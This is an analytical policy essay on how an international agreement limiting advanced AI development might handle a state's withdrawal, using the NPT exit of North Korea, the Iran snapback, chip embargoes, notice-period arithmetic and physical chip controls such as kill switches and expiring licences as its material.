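On 14 June 1946, at the start of efforts to control nuclear weapons, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. He insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first, and it wouldn't give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually find a majority. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based the plan, thought the quarrel over the veto missed the point, because punishing a great power meant war under any voting rule.

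Both objections apply to AI. China would fear being outvoted by American allies, and a majority vote wouldn't make a strike on China or the United States any safer. But Acheson's objection is weaker against milder decisions. China stayed in the IAEA after losing the 1993 vote, so great powers can evidently tolerate factual findings made by majority vote.

A more modest idea is to settle the response before any state leaves. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, proposed that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution defining any notice of withdrawal from the NPT as a threat to peace. Ford also describes a narrower version that would apply only to states the IAEA had already found in violation, which would have covered North Korea in 2003. Bunn and Rhinelander cite Resolution 1540 of 2004 as a precedent, because in it the Council set general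 rules on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

The Council has never adopted Goldschmidt's resolution. Ford blames Russia and China, but also says many non-aligned states consider the NPT unfair and don't want it to become harder to leave. He takes seriously the objection that it is unfair to change a treaty's terms after states have joined, and that a country facing invasion might have a good reason to withdraw. An AI agreement could avoid the first problem by including the rule from the beginning. The larger weakness is that even if the Council adopted Goldschmidt's resolution, it would still have to vote on the penalties, and a permanent member could veto them.

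The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the purpose of that second vote. Under its "snapback" clause, a participant could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto the suspension, so the veto favoured enforcement. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

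The snapback got past the veto, but enforcing the sanctions has been harder. Russia says the snapback was illegal, and the Council never approved the experts who were to monitor the sanctions. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, reports that on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate, with 11 members in favour and two abstaining. An automatic trigger can create a legal duty within a month, but it can't make a large trading partner carry it out. An AI agreement would also need penalties ready from its first day, because it would have no old ones to revive as the Iran deal did. Even so, thirty days is well within the 133 days of the worked example, and no other arrangement tried so far has worked nearly as fast against the wishes of two permanent members.

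### A coalition that controls the chips

States that control the supply of chips could act without a Security Council vote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state not found compliant with international safeguards. The agreement would start from the existing export controls of the United States and its allies, which already cover bottlenecks such as lithography machines and chip-design software. Such a coalition could respond within days, much as the United States stopped oil shipments to North Korea without asking the Security Council.

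A chip embargo is probably the best instrument available against a state that imports its chips, but it only slows expansion and leaves installed chips running. Suppliers also lose sales and may gradually abandon it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes shared export controls as possible but difficult to design so that they withstand a member's later decision to break the agreement.

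China would be a harder target. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, and a penalty already in force can't deter withdrawal. An AI agreement might have to relax the controls first so that China had something to lose by leaving, but China could still use the chips it had bought under the relaxed rules if it left anyway. China could also retaliate, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need.

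The coalition would be weakest against the United States, because it would have lost its leader. The key suppliers in Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American technology, and Taiwan also depends on American arms. Neither country seems likely to cut off Nvidia to punish an American withdrawal. Finke, who assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, concludes that little besides reputation would hold the great powers to an AI agreement. He adds that a good reputation matters most while states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and he isn't sure they will keep gaining from it.

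## Does a notice period matter more or less when breakout is fast?

When North Korea left the NPT, it claimed that only one day of the treaty's three-month notice period remained. Draft AI agreements set longer notice periods, from four to twelve months. The extra months help only if the departing state keeps to the agreement's limits until its withdrawal takes effect, and a state that could break out quickly has a strong reason to violate them.

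### How three months became one day

Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) write in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the three months' notice was meant to give members of the Security Council time to consult each other, find out what the exit was likely to lead to, and negotiate a resolution. Both men had helped negotiate the treaty, Bunn for the United States and Timerbaev for the Soviet Union. Later proposals added inspections. Bunn and Rhinelander report that a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded that a notice of withdrawal should prompt an immediate check on whether the state had complied with the treaty. Other governments can also use the time to talk the state out of leaving or to prepare for its departure.

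In 1993, negotiations took place during North Korea's three-month notice period, and North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, North Korea offered no inspections during those months, so the notice period allowed time for negotiations but produced little information.

In January 2003 North Korea counted the days that had run on its 1993 withdrawal notice toward the required notice period. It had suspended that notice after 91 of the 92 days between 12 March and 12 June 1993 (Bunn and Timerbaev round this to 89 of 90). Relying on the old notice weakened North Korea's case. If the 1993 notice was still running, its official reasons for leaving were those it gave in 1993, a military exercise that had long since ended and the alleged bias of the IAEA. It could not add newer grievances, such as President Bush's "axis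 of evil" speech.

Some experts treated the 2003 announcement as a new notice, which would have taken effect on 10 April. The Security Council met on 9 April but did not agree on anything. So even if North Korea had waited the full three months, the Council would probably have done no more than it did.

An AI agreement could close this loophole with one sentence requiring a state that suspends its notice to start again from zero. But that rule would also make suspension less attractive. North Korea may have found it easier to suspend its exit in 1993 because it gave up so little, and the suspension kept it in the treaty for almost ten more years. As a compromise, the agreement could let a state suspend its notice for a month or two while talks continue without losing the days already counted, and cancel the notice after that.

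### Twelve months to disarm, or four months to keep up

Article XV of the MIRI draft sets out the exit terms. In the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, the article copies the NPT's wording about "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests". Under this version, a withdrawing country must give the agreement's technical body twelve months' notice, but does not have to say what the extraordinary events were.

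During the twelve months, the departing state must help the technical body certify that it will be unable to develop, train, post-train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. Post-training is the further training that makes a raw model useful. The state would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. According to the article, cooperation helps everyone avoid the "Protective Actions" described earlier, such as sabotage and air strikes.

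A state that completed this procedure would be legally free to build dangerous AI but physically unable to. That might suit a government that does not want to build superintelligence but dislikes foreign inspectors or being governed by a council of two great powers. A government that does want to build it gains nothing from the procedure and will presumably refuse. Its refusal would still warn other governments. If guards turn inspectors away in the second week, the warning comes more than eleven months before the legal exit. But Article XV itself sets no deadlines within the year, so a state could cooperate slowly and leave the important steps until last. A schedule that starts with the largest clusters would make stalling easier to recognise.

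Finke recommends four months, for almost the opposite reason. He intends the exit clause for a law-abiding member that wants to leave because somebody outside the agreement is catching up. The outsider was far behind, but it now has enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Finke wants the members to be free to respond before it overtakes them. He assumes that the limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a leading training run today. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gives notice when construction begins is free by about the time the outsider can start training.

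Four months is therefore the longest that Finke's members can safely wait. If they had to wait twelve, the outsider could train for eight months before the members were released from the agreement. By this reasoning, the notice period should be shorter when construction is faster, whereas a drafter worried about the departing state itself would want a longer one.

The four-month figure depends heavily on the size of the limit. Finke notes that construction would be faster if the agreement restricted smaller data centres, and the MIRI cap would restrict very small ones. An outsider could fit the chips for a forbidden run into an existing building within weeks, and no notice period of a useful length would let members keep up. However, members might detect an outsider's growth early. Finke assumes that they cannot reliably predict or prevent it, but accepts that this may be wrong if the agreement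 monitors chips on a large scale. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China halted together, the next closest country would need a couple of years to catch up with them.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could compete. He cites the disputes over exits from the NPT and the American–Soviet missile-defence treaty, and the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The naval treaty is a strange model for an agreement without a withdrawal clause, since Finke notes in his own survey that any party could end it with two years' notice and that Japan did.

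Omitting an exit clause also wouldn't settle whether a state may withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention, the general law of treaties, a state can't withdraw from a treaty that has none unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Where withdrawal is allowed, the default notice is twelve months. A state may also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed, and Finke thinks the arrival of a capable outsider might qualify. Without a clause, a state could make any of these arguments for leaving, and other governments would have no agreed date from which to count.

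### What other treaties require

Notice periods vary a lot across existing treaties. According to Finke's survey, the Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty required six, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve. Under that last treaty, a state at war when its notice expires stays bound until the war ends. Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. This error doesn't affect his recommendation, which is still for a period slightly longer than the NPT's.

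The best-known data come from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which studied 86 international agreements. Finke calculates that four months is at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so most of the agreements require longer notice. Koremenos and Nau also found that agreements with an enforcement problem, where each member gains by breaking the rules while the others keep them, tend to have longer notice periods, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). An AI agreement would have a severe enforcement problem.

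That supports a long notice period, but not strongly, because it shows what negotiators choose rather than what works. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) argues that details such as notice periods are there to stop states from exploiting their right to leave. The NPT was written for a serious enforcement problem, yet its notice period is only three months. The superpowers that drafted it borrowed from a test-ban treaty that they wanted to be able to leave quickly themselves.

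### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows when notice makes a difference. The model below is an illustration and not a forecast:

margin = cN + B − h − R

N is the length of the notice period, and c is the share of it, from 0 to 1, during which the limits hold in practice. B is the breakout time and h is the head start, so B − h is the work still to do when the limits stop holding. R is the response time, counted from the announcement. If the margin is positive, other states' countermeasures take effect before the departing state reaches the forbidden capability.

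For North Korea in 2003, take the first 8 kilograms of separated plutonium as the forbidden capability. Starting from nothing it would have needed about 26 months, and the stored fuel rods saved about 24 of them. The Security Council took 45 months to impose sanctions. North Korea restarted its reactor within weeks, so c was zero:

0 + 26 − 24 − 45 = −43 months

If North Korea had given three full months' notice and kept to the limits, the margin would have been −40. The margin would have been almost +2 with no notice if the Council had acted within five days, as it did after the nuclear test.

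The response time in the model is fixed, so the model overstates the value of notice periods in a case like this one. The Council was in effect waiting for a nuclear test. If a longer notice period had delayed the test, it would probably have delayed the sanctions too.

The table applies the model to AI, with times in months. A breakout time of four months is close to the 133 days in the earlier example. A response time of twelve months is a guess, much shorter than in 2003 but longer than the thirty-day snapback in the Iran deal.

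| Case | N | c | B | h | R | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months' notice, kept | 12 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 12 | +4 |
| Twelve months' notice, ignored | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 | −8 |
| Four months' notice, kept | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 12 | −4 |
| Kept, with a three-month head start | 12 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | +1 |
| Kept, with breakout in two weeks | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 12 | +0.5 |
| Ignored, but breakout takes two years | 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 12 | +12 |
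| Ignored, but others respond in a month | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | +3 |

If a state honors a twelve-month notice period, other governments get twelve more months of warning, whether breakout takes two weeks or two years. The faster the breakout, the larger the share of the total warning that comes from the notice. If breakout takes two years, governments have 36 months of warning, and the notice provides a third of it. The notice provides three-quarters of the warning if breakout takes four months, and almost all of it if breakout takes two weeks.

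This holds only if the state can't use the notice period to prepare. A state could obey the training limit while it builds data centres, connects power and assembles a team. Finke raises the same problem for agreements with a fixed end date, since developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare before they do. Suppose a state needs four months to house its chips and four more to train. If it houses the chips during a twelve-month notice period, the notice delays it by eight months, not twelve. The certification in the MIRI draft is meant to prevent this, because a state that is dismantling its clusters can't be expanding them.

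### Why a fast state would ignore its notice

The first two rows of the table differ only in whether the state honors its notice period, and this decides whether it succeeds. At the break-even point, c is two-thirds, so the limits hold for eight of the twelve months and the countermeasures arrive just as the state finishes.

Whether a notice period can change the outcome depends on how fast other governments respond. If the notice period is twelve months and breakout takes four, notice matters only when governments need between four and sixteen months to respond. Faster governments will be in time even if the departing state ignores the notice period, and slower ones will be late even if it waits. Within that range, the state will be stopped only if it waits. The notice period is therefore most valuable to other governments in the cases where the departing state gains most by ignoring it.

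A 12-month notice period matters more when breakout is fast, because it is decisive in more cases. If breakout takes two years, notice is decisive only when other states need between 24 and 36 months to respond, which would be unusually slow for diplomacy. If breakout takes two weeks, notice is decisive for any response time from two weeks to twelve and a half months, which covers most responses that governments could realistically organise. However, fast breakout also makes a withdrawing state less likely to observe the notice period.

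North Korea's breakout was well outside the range in which a notice period could be decisive. It would have lost almost nothing by waiting three months, because the sanctions were almost four years away. Its one-day notice is poor evidence of how a state behaves when waiting would make it lose what it is leaving the treaty to get, though a government that won't wait even when it has little to lose seems unlikely to wait when it has more at stake.

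States sometimes serve long notice periods in full. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreement barred withdrawals in its first three years and then required a further twelve months' notice (Huikuri 2023). The exit took effect in November 2020 and lasted 107 days before the next administration rejoined. Waiting did the United States little harm, because the agreement lets countries set their own emissions targets and the United States had little to gain by breaking it early. A state leaving an AI agreement to build a system that would give it a decisive advantage would have much more to gain from an early breach.

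Satellites can't measure c, so a prudent government would plan as if it were zero unless inspectors could show otherwise.

The last row of the table suggests a way to make a state observe the limits during its notice period. If the state needs four months to finish and knows that a breach will bring countermeasures within a month, it can't expect to finish before they arrive. The agreement would need penalties that start automatically at the first breach or the first refusal of an inspector. The month has to include the time needed to discover the breach. If breakout takes two weeks, no penalty would arrive in time, and only a physical restraint such as a lock on the chips could keep c above zero.

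### Would rivals wait?

In the model so far, other states keep to the limits during the notice period, but they may not. Finke cites an estimate that American AI models are about seven months ahead of China's. If China gave twelve months' notice and started training at once while the United States stayed within the limits, the American lead could be gone before the notice expired. The United States would know this on the first day and could give notice too, or begin training in secret, and then nobody would be keeping to the limits.

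A race of this kind would also undermine the best use governments made of the notice period in 1993, which was to persuade North Korea to stay. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on the second-to-last day, when the treaty was still intact. The suspension would have achieved much less if other states had already started their own weapons programmes. An AI agreement could reduce this danger by restricting other members during a notice period to a list of reversible steps, such as drafting sanctions, reserving electricity, or buying chips and leaving them switched off under inspection.

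Rivals might also attack during the notice period. They would know the date after which the departing state will be harder to stop, and until then they would have recent records of where its chips are, so a government already considering force would have a reason to use it early. A longer notice period makes an attack less urgent because sanctions and talks have time to work. But if breakout takes only weeks, even the early months feel dangerous, because nobody can be sure that the state is waiting for the period to end.

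The fear of attack would affect honest states as well. A state that announces its exit tells its rivals when to start preparing. If the announcement mainly brings inspectors, sanctions and the threat of air strikes, a state may prefer to stay in the agreement, work in secret and announce its exit only when it has almost finished. In the model, a harsher notice period would then raise h. Article XV offers some reassurance by saying that cooperation helps to avoid Protective Actions, but it doesn't guarantee that a cooperating state will be safe. Guaranteeing safety to states that pass each inspection would give them a better reason to announce early.

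### Would states still join?

Governments that fear being trapped may refuse to sign at all. This is partly why the 1963 test-ban treaty had an exit clause, which the NPT inherited. Bunn and Timerbaev recall that American negotiators needed a right to withdraw so that the Senate would consent. Senators worried that China, which was not expected to join, might soon test a nuclear weapon above ground, as it did in 1964. Their worry was an early example of Finke's outsider problem. The first British and American draft listed a test by a non-member as a ground for leaving. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did not want the text to hint at China, and the negotiators settled on the vaguer phrase "extraordinary events".

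Statistical evidence on whether long notice deters members is thin. Peacock and colleagues examined 619 environmental treaties and found that about 34% required exactly twelve months' notice and only about 2%, or roughly a dozen treaties, required more. From 2004 to 2014, states were over ten times more likely to sign a treaty with more than twelve months' notice than one with exactly twelve, but in the previous decade they were less likely to. With so few treaties requiring longer notice, a few popular ones could account for either result. Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer the kinds of clause they have signed before, which favours the twelve months in the MIRI draft. But a great power would examine an AI agreement far more carefully than a fisheries treaty, because leaving a fisheries treaty a year late rarely threatens a country's survival.

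Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so they will want a credible way to leave an agreement. He thinks a member with too little freedom to leave is more likely to break it. If he is right, lengthening the notice period N beyond some point lowers c, the share of it that states observe, and the warning other governments actually get, cN, could shrink. For example, other governments gain six months from a 24-month notice period if states observe only a quarter of it, but eight months from an eight-month period observed in full.

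The agreement could partly avoid this trade-off by dealing with the outsider separately. Members who fear being overtaken could stay if they were allowed to train larger models, so the agreement could raise the cap for all of them once inspectors or intelligence services confirmed that an outsider was close. Individual withdrawal could then still require twelve months' notice. But the United States and China would have to agree that the threat was real, and whichever was further ahead would have a reason to deny it.

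## Which obligations could still bind a state after it leaves?

Once a withdrawal takes effect, a state no longer has to carry out the treaty, but three constraints can remain. The state may still be liable for breaches it committed as a member. It may have made promises that expressly continue after withdrawal, such as keeping certain equipment in peaceful use or returning it to the supplier. Other states may also have removed or locked its equipment in ways that don't depend on its cooperation. North Korea faced no such physical restriction. Its reactor, stored fuel and separation plant were all on its own territory, protected only by seals and cameras.

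### What nuclear law leaves in force

Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* releases a departing state from "any obligation further to perform the treaty" but preserves any right or obligation that the treaty created while the state was a party. Both rules apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so negotiators can write duties that continue after a state leaves.

The United States took a similar position on old breaches at the NPT's review conference in May 2005. Its delegate, Sally Horn, said that a state that leaves without remedying its violations "remains accountable for those violations even after it withdraws" (main points of the speech reproduced in Cirincione 2005, *No Easy Out*). On this view, North Korea still owes the IAEA an account of the plutonium it separated before 1992.

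Under an AI agreement, this liability would also cover a state that ignored its notice period. If the state had to give 12 months' notice and began a forbidden training run in the second week, it would commit the breach as a member and remain liable after it left. The remedy is less clear, because nobody could confirm that the state had deleted every copy of the model, whereas a state that hid plutonium can hand it over for inspectors to weigh. Other governments could still demand compensation or impose sanctions, but a state that expects a decisive advantage from the model may accept those consequences.

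The NPT does little to keep obligations in force after a state leaves. The safeguards agreement that non-nuclear-weapon members must sign lasts only as long as their membership, so North Korea's lapsed if its exit was valid. Ford points out that an older type of safeguards agreement covers particular equipment or material and doesn't depend on the NPT. He wants members to agree in advance that these older safeguards will take effect if they leave. Goldschmidt proposed something similar for enrichment and separation plants, under agreements that a state could not cancel.

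Governments have also sought ways to recover goods they supplied. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Pursues Penalty for Renouncing NPT* reported that in 2013 Thomas Countryman, a US assistant secretary of state, worried that a country could accept peaceful nuclear help as a member and then leave and "apply those technologies for nuclear weapons purposes". Horn had suggested in her speech that suppliers write a right of return into their contracts, and that the Security Council could order the goods back if necessary. She noted that the IAEA's statute already lets the agency take back what it has supplied if the recipient breaks its safeguards agreement and doesn't correct the breach. But Ford finds only one collective result of these proposals, a 2009 Council resolution that "encouraged" suppliers to seek the return of their goods and "urged" states to make permanent safeguards a condition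 of supply, without requiring either.

A right of return would have recovered little from North Korea, which had built the Yongbyon reactor and separation plant itself and had burned the fuel oil it received. When the consortium building the two promised power reactors suspended work in 2003, North Korea refused to let it take its vehicles and construction equipment home. North Korea also had an older type of safeguards agreement, signed in 1977 for a small Soviet research reactor, but it had expelled that reactor's inspectors along with all the others. It readmitted inspectors between 2007 and 2009 under a new bargain, not because it accepted an old duty. The NPT's members couldn't agree on whether North Korea had left. Ford recounts that at their conferences its name plate stayed behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would have implied that the country was still a member, and discarding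 it would have implied that it was not.

A right of return might work better for imported AI chips. A state that buys chips abroad could agree by contract to return them if it leaves the agreement, and the chip register would list the serial numbers of the chips the supplier could reclaim. The state could still refuse, as North Korea did with the vehicles.

### Is Resolution 1718 a precedent?

Besides relying on contracts, the MIRI draft says that a state which has withdrawn "remains subject to Protective Actions", including sabotage and air strikes, if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards superintelligence (Article XV, paragraph 4). Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent, because the Security Council used it to sanction North Korea in 2006 even though the country had left the NPT.

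The Security Council sanctioned North Korea after it left the NPT, but the duty it enforced came from the UN Charter. Paulus and Müller (2006) examined the resolution three weeks after the vote in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*. The resolution demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty. It also decided that North Korea must give up its nuclear weapons and "act strictly in accordance with the obligations applicable to parties" to the NPT. The Council never declared that North Korea was still a party. It wrote the treaty's requirements into a binding decision under Chapter VII of the Charter, which North Korea had to obey as a UN member. Paulus and Müller add that this duty is stricter than the original, since a state may withdraw from the NPT but cannot lawfully escape a Chapter VII decision.

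North Korea's past membership mattered little to this reasoning. When India and Pakistan, which had never belonged to the NPT, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council urged them to join it. That appeal wasn't binding, but it shows that the Council can respond to a nuclear test whatever the state's history with the treaty. Similarly, Ford writes in New Paradigms Forum's *What Like-Minded States Can do to Deter Withdrawal from the NPT* that the sanctions punished North Korea's weapons development and testing more than its withdrawal.

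Resolution 1718 therefore supports the claim that leaving a treaty doesn't put a state beyond the Council's reach, but it is a poor precedent for paragraph 4. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006), the Council acted under Article 41 of the Charter, which allows only measures short of force. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would let a single party bomb a data centre without any vote.

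The resolution didn't secure compliance either. North Korea's ambassador "totally rejected" it on the day of the vote. After the second nuclear test, the Council had to repeat its demand that North Korea retract its withdrawal (Nautilus Institute, *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences were not enough to stop the programme.

Paragraph 4 is better understood as a warning than as an obligation. The draft already permits Protective Actions against states that never joined, so the paragraph puts a former member in the same position. The drafters could argue that a departing state accepted the paragraph when it joined and remains bound by it, because Article 70 of the Vienna Convention lets a treaty provide for duties that continue after withdrawal. That argument might hold for inspections or the return of chips. It is much weaker for air strikes,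 because the Convention also voids any treaty that conflicts with a "peremptory norm", a rule that states may not contract out of, and lawyers generally count the ban on aggression among these. The draft justifies such attacks by treating the prevention of superintelligence as self-defence. If so, the danger would make the attack lawful, whether or not the target had ever joined the treaty.

### Four ways to restrict the chips

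Physical restrictions avoid these legal problems because nobody has to persuade the departing state to honour them. The MIRI draft includes one, the removal or destruction of chips before exit. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, expiring licences and data centres in third countries in their notes, but left them out of the draft to keep to "minimal deterrence methods".

Removal is the simplest to carry out. During its notice period, the departing state would ship its large clusters and chip-making equipment to an approved custodian abroad or permanently disable them. Similarly, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal. That uranium was still in Russia after the United States quit the deal in 2018, so Iran had to enrich more to rebuild its stock.

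Training takes proportionally longer with fewer chips. If the state in the earlier example lost nine-tenths of its 100,000 H100s, its 133-day run would take ten times as long. Removing the chips requires only lorries or a shredder, but inspectors have to know how many there are, and any hidden chips would stay behind. The state must also cooperate until the removal is finished, since it would keep half its chips if it changed its mind halfway through.

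The side receiving a departing state's chips could abuse their removal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier public version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would have the agreement's own agency approve who controls the surrendered chips. The later version gives that decision to the Executive Council of the United States and China. If the United States left, it would need China's consent to where its chips went, and China could delay the process or demand something in return.

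A mutual kill switch would leave the chips where they are. American and Chinese officials would install devices in each other's large clusters, and either government could then permanently shut off the other's chips. In one design, a chip would check the shutdown command for the right digital signature before obeying it, then destroy a circuit the chip needs to run. If this worked, other states could respond to an exit within minutes, and the departing state would have to buy new chips.

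However, the command has to reach the chip, and the departing state controls the building. It could cut the cable or remove the device before announcing its exit. Scher and colleagues suggest that remote methods like this need only "a little technological investment", which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of two to five years for tamper-resistant chips. They also believe current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit.

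Kill switches would be dangerous even if they worked perfectly. A government could use one in a trade dispute or an unrelated war, and a hacker who stole the signing key could shut down a country's data centres. The departing state could also secretly remove the switches from its own clusters, then announce its exit and shut off its rival's chips the same day, so a measure meant to discourage withdrawal would help it win the AI race.

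Expiring licences are safer in this respect because chips stop working unless their licences are renewed. Factories would build a lock into every new AI chip that let it run only with a current licence approved by several parties. If a state withdrew, the others would stop approving its licences, and its chips would stop working when their last licences expired. Disconnecting the chips wouldn't keep them running, because they couldn't receive renewals.

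The length of the licence determines how much computing a departing state can still do. With 30 days left, a state with 100,000 chips could finish about 23% of a Grok 3-scale run, and with seven days left, about 5%. In both cases it would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in seven hours. Shorter licences give better protection, but they also make an honest operator more likely to lose the use of its chips because a renewal arrives late.

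Negotiators would also have to decide how many parties must approve a renewal. If all of them must, any one government can shut down another's chips by refusing. If three out of five are enough, no single government can do this, but a departing state with two allies in the group can renew its own licence. Neither rule works in an agreement between only the United States and China. If both must approve, each can shut down the other's chips by letting the licence expire, and if one approval is enough, a departing state can renew its own licence.

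Some of the technology for licences exists, since chipmakers already sell processors with features that customers unlock by digital licence. But those locks need to withstand only customers, and a government could spend years trying to break them in its own laboratories. The locks would also not affect chips made before the rule took effect, and a state with its own factories, as China increasingly has, could make chips without them.

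Hosting data centres in third countries requires the least new technology, because companies already rent computing power across borders. A state would place its largest clusters abroad and use them remotely, and the host country would confiscate or destroy them if the state withdrew. This would affect breakout time as much as removing the chips would, but the chips would already be abroad when the state announced its withdrawal. Setting this up would be slow, since even the fastest large data centre took about four months to build.

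The host would gain a good deal of power. It could seize the chips for its own use, charge more to keep them running or spy on the work. It would need plenty of electricity and would have to be willing to confiscate American or Chinese property. A small neutral country might give in to pressure from the owner, while a large one might want the chips for itself.

### What nobody can take back

Suppliers can also cut off cloud access and spare parts. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, but a ban on spare parts takes effect only as equipment fails. If one chip in ten failed each year and the state couldn't replace any of them, it would lose less than 4% of its chips during a 133-day training run, but about a third over four years. A parts embargo would therefore hurt a slow programme far more than a fast breakout.

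Other states can't take back a model's weights, because the departing state can keep a copy on a portable drive. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on licensed chips would help against theft, but the developer that trained the model could still keep an unencrypted copy.

Knowledge of how to train models is even harder to take back. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that banning research is difficult when this knowledge is so widespread.

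Researchers can move, though. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, so they would have less reason to sell their skills. After a state leaves an AI agreement, other states could offer its leading researchers jobs and asylum. If the state let them go, this could slow a programme that depends on a few hundred specialists.

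### Why speed favours restrictions already in place

A state's promise to behave well after leaving is much less useful if it can break out quickly. Suppose a state promises to admit inspectors for five years after its exit, then turns them away on the first day. Other governments have to organise a response, just as they would if it had ignored its notice period, and a fast state can complete its breakout before they do. Liability for earlier breaches has the same weakness, since it also depends on enforcement afterwards.

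A physical restriction makes breakout take longer, so it can help even if other governments respond slowly. It becomes more valuable as breakout gets faster, but it also has to be more complete. To keep the state with 100,000 chips from finishing for a full year, others would have to remove about 64% of them if training took 133 days. If better methods cut the training time to two weeks, they would have to remove about 96%. Fewer than 4,000 overlooked chips would then be enough for the state to finish within the year, and intelligence services might not find a site of that size. Faster training also weakens licences, because a two-week run could finish before a 30-day licence expires.

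Drafters should therefore design these restrictions for the fastest breakout they consider plausible during the life of the agreement, which may be much faster than what is possible at signing. They should also prefer measures that are fully in place before a state gives notice, such as foreign hosting and expiring licences. Removal during the notice period is less reliable because a state in a hurry is the most likely to refuse it.

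### Would a great power hand over the switch?

One objection is that neither the United States nor China would let its main rival turn off its computers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any. Since China objected to a suspected switch in chips it buys, it is unlikely to install one in its own data centres.

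Military computers would be harder still. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist even monitoring, and their draft allows different verification methods for sensitive sites. If those sites were also exempt from kill switches and licences, a state planning a breakout would naturally start there.

States have sometimes let a foreign country control something vital to them. Ford describes NATO's nuclear sharing, under which the United States stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries but kept control of them unless it chose to release them in a war. The allies accepted this from the country that protected them, though Britain and France still kept their own nuclear forces. The closest parallel in AI is a country that relies on American or Chinese chips. Its supplier could make expiring licences a condition of sale and treat a refusal as a sign of bad intentions,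 as Ford recommends for contracts that require the return of nuclear goods.

For the two leading powers, a cap on the number of chips each may install is more realistic than an off switch. A cap would lengthen both powers' breakout time, and neither could use it to attack the other, although each would have to trust the other's chip count.

The drafters are unsure about this part of their proposal. In the earlier version, published by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they warn that they are "not well-versed in international law" and that many of their numbers are guesses. One of the later draft's writers has since said in an online discussion that they don't have much confidence in the particular withdrawal terms. The same writer doubts that leaving would be attractive, because members would have chips to run existing AI models, while outsiders would get none or risk having their projects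 disrupted. This gives countries that have to import their chips a strong reason to stay, but the United States and China, whose exit would matter most, have much less to fear from losing access.

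## Are other treaty exits better guides than North Korea's?

When North Korea left the NPT, it was poor, isolated and decades behind the nuclear powers. The two countries whose exit from an AI agreement would matter most, the United States and China, are rich, trade with almost everyone and lead in AI. The arms control treaties that the United States and Russia have abandoned since 2001 may therefore be better precedents.

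### How great powers leave

| Case | Notice | Stated reason | Conduct before the treaty ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | One day (three months required) | American hostility | Expelled inspectors | UN sanctions after 45 months |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001–02 | Six months, served in full | Missile threats from terrorists and "rogue" states | Kept to the limits | Russia dropped another treaty the next day |
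| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 2019 | Six months, served in full | Russian cheating | Suspended its obligations from the start, but tested no banned missile | Russia suspended its own obligations at once |
| Russia, New START, 2023 | None, because it suspended the treaty without leaving | Western hostility over Ukraine | Stopped inspections and data, promised to keep the limits | The United States withheld its own data; the treaty expired in 2026 |

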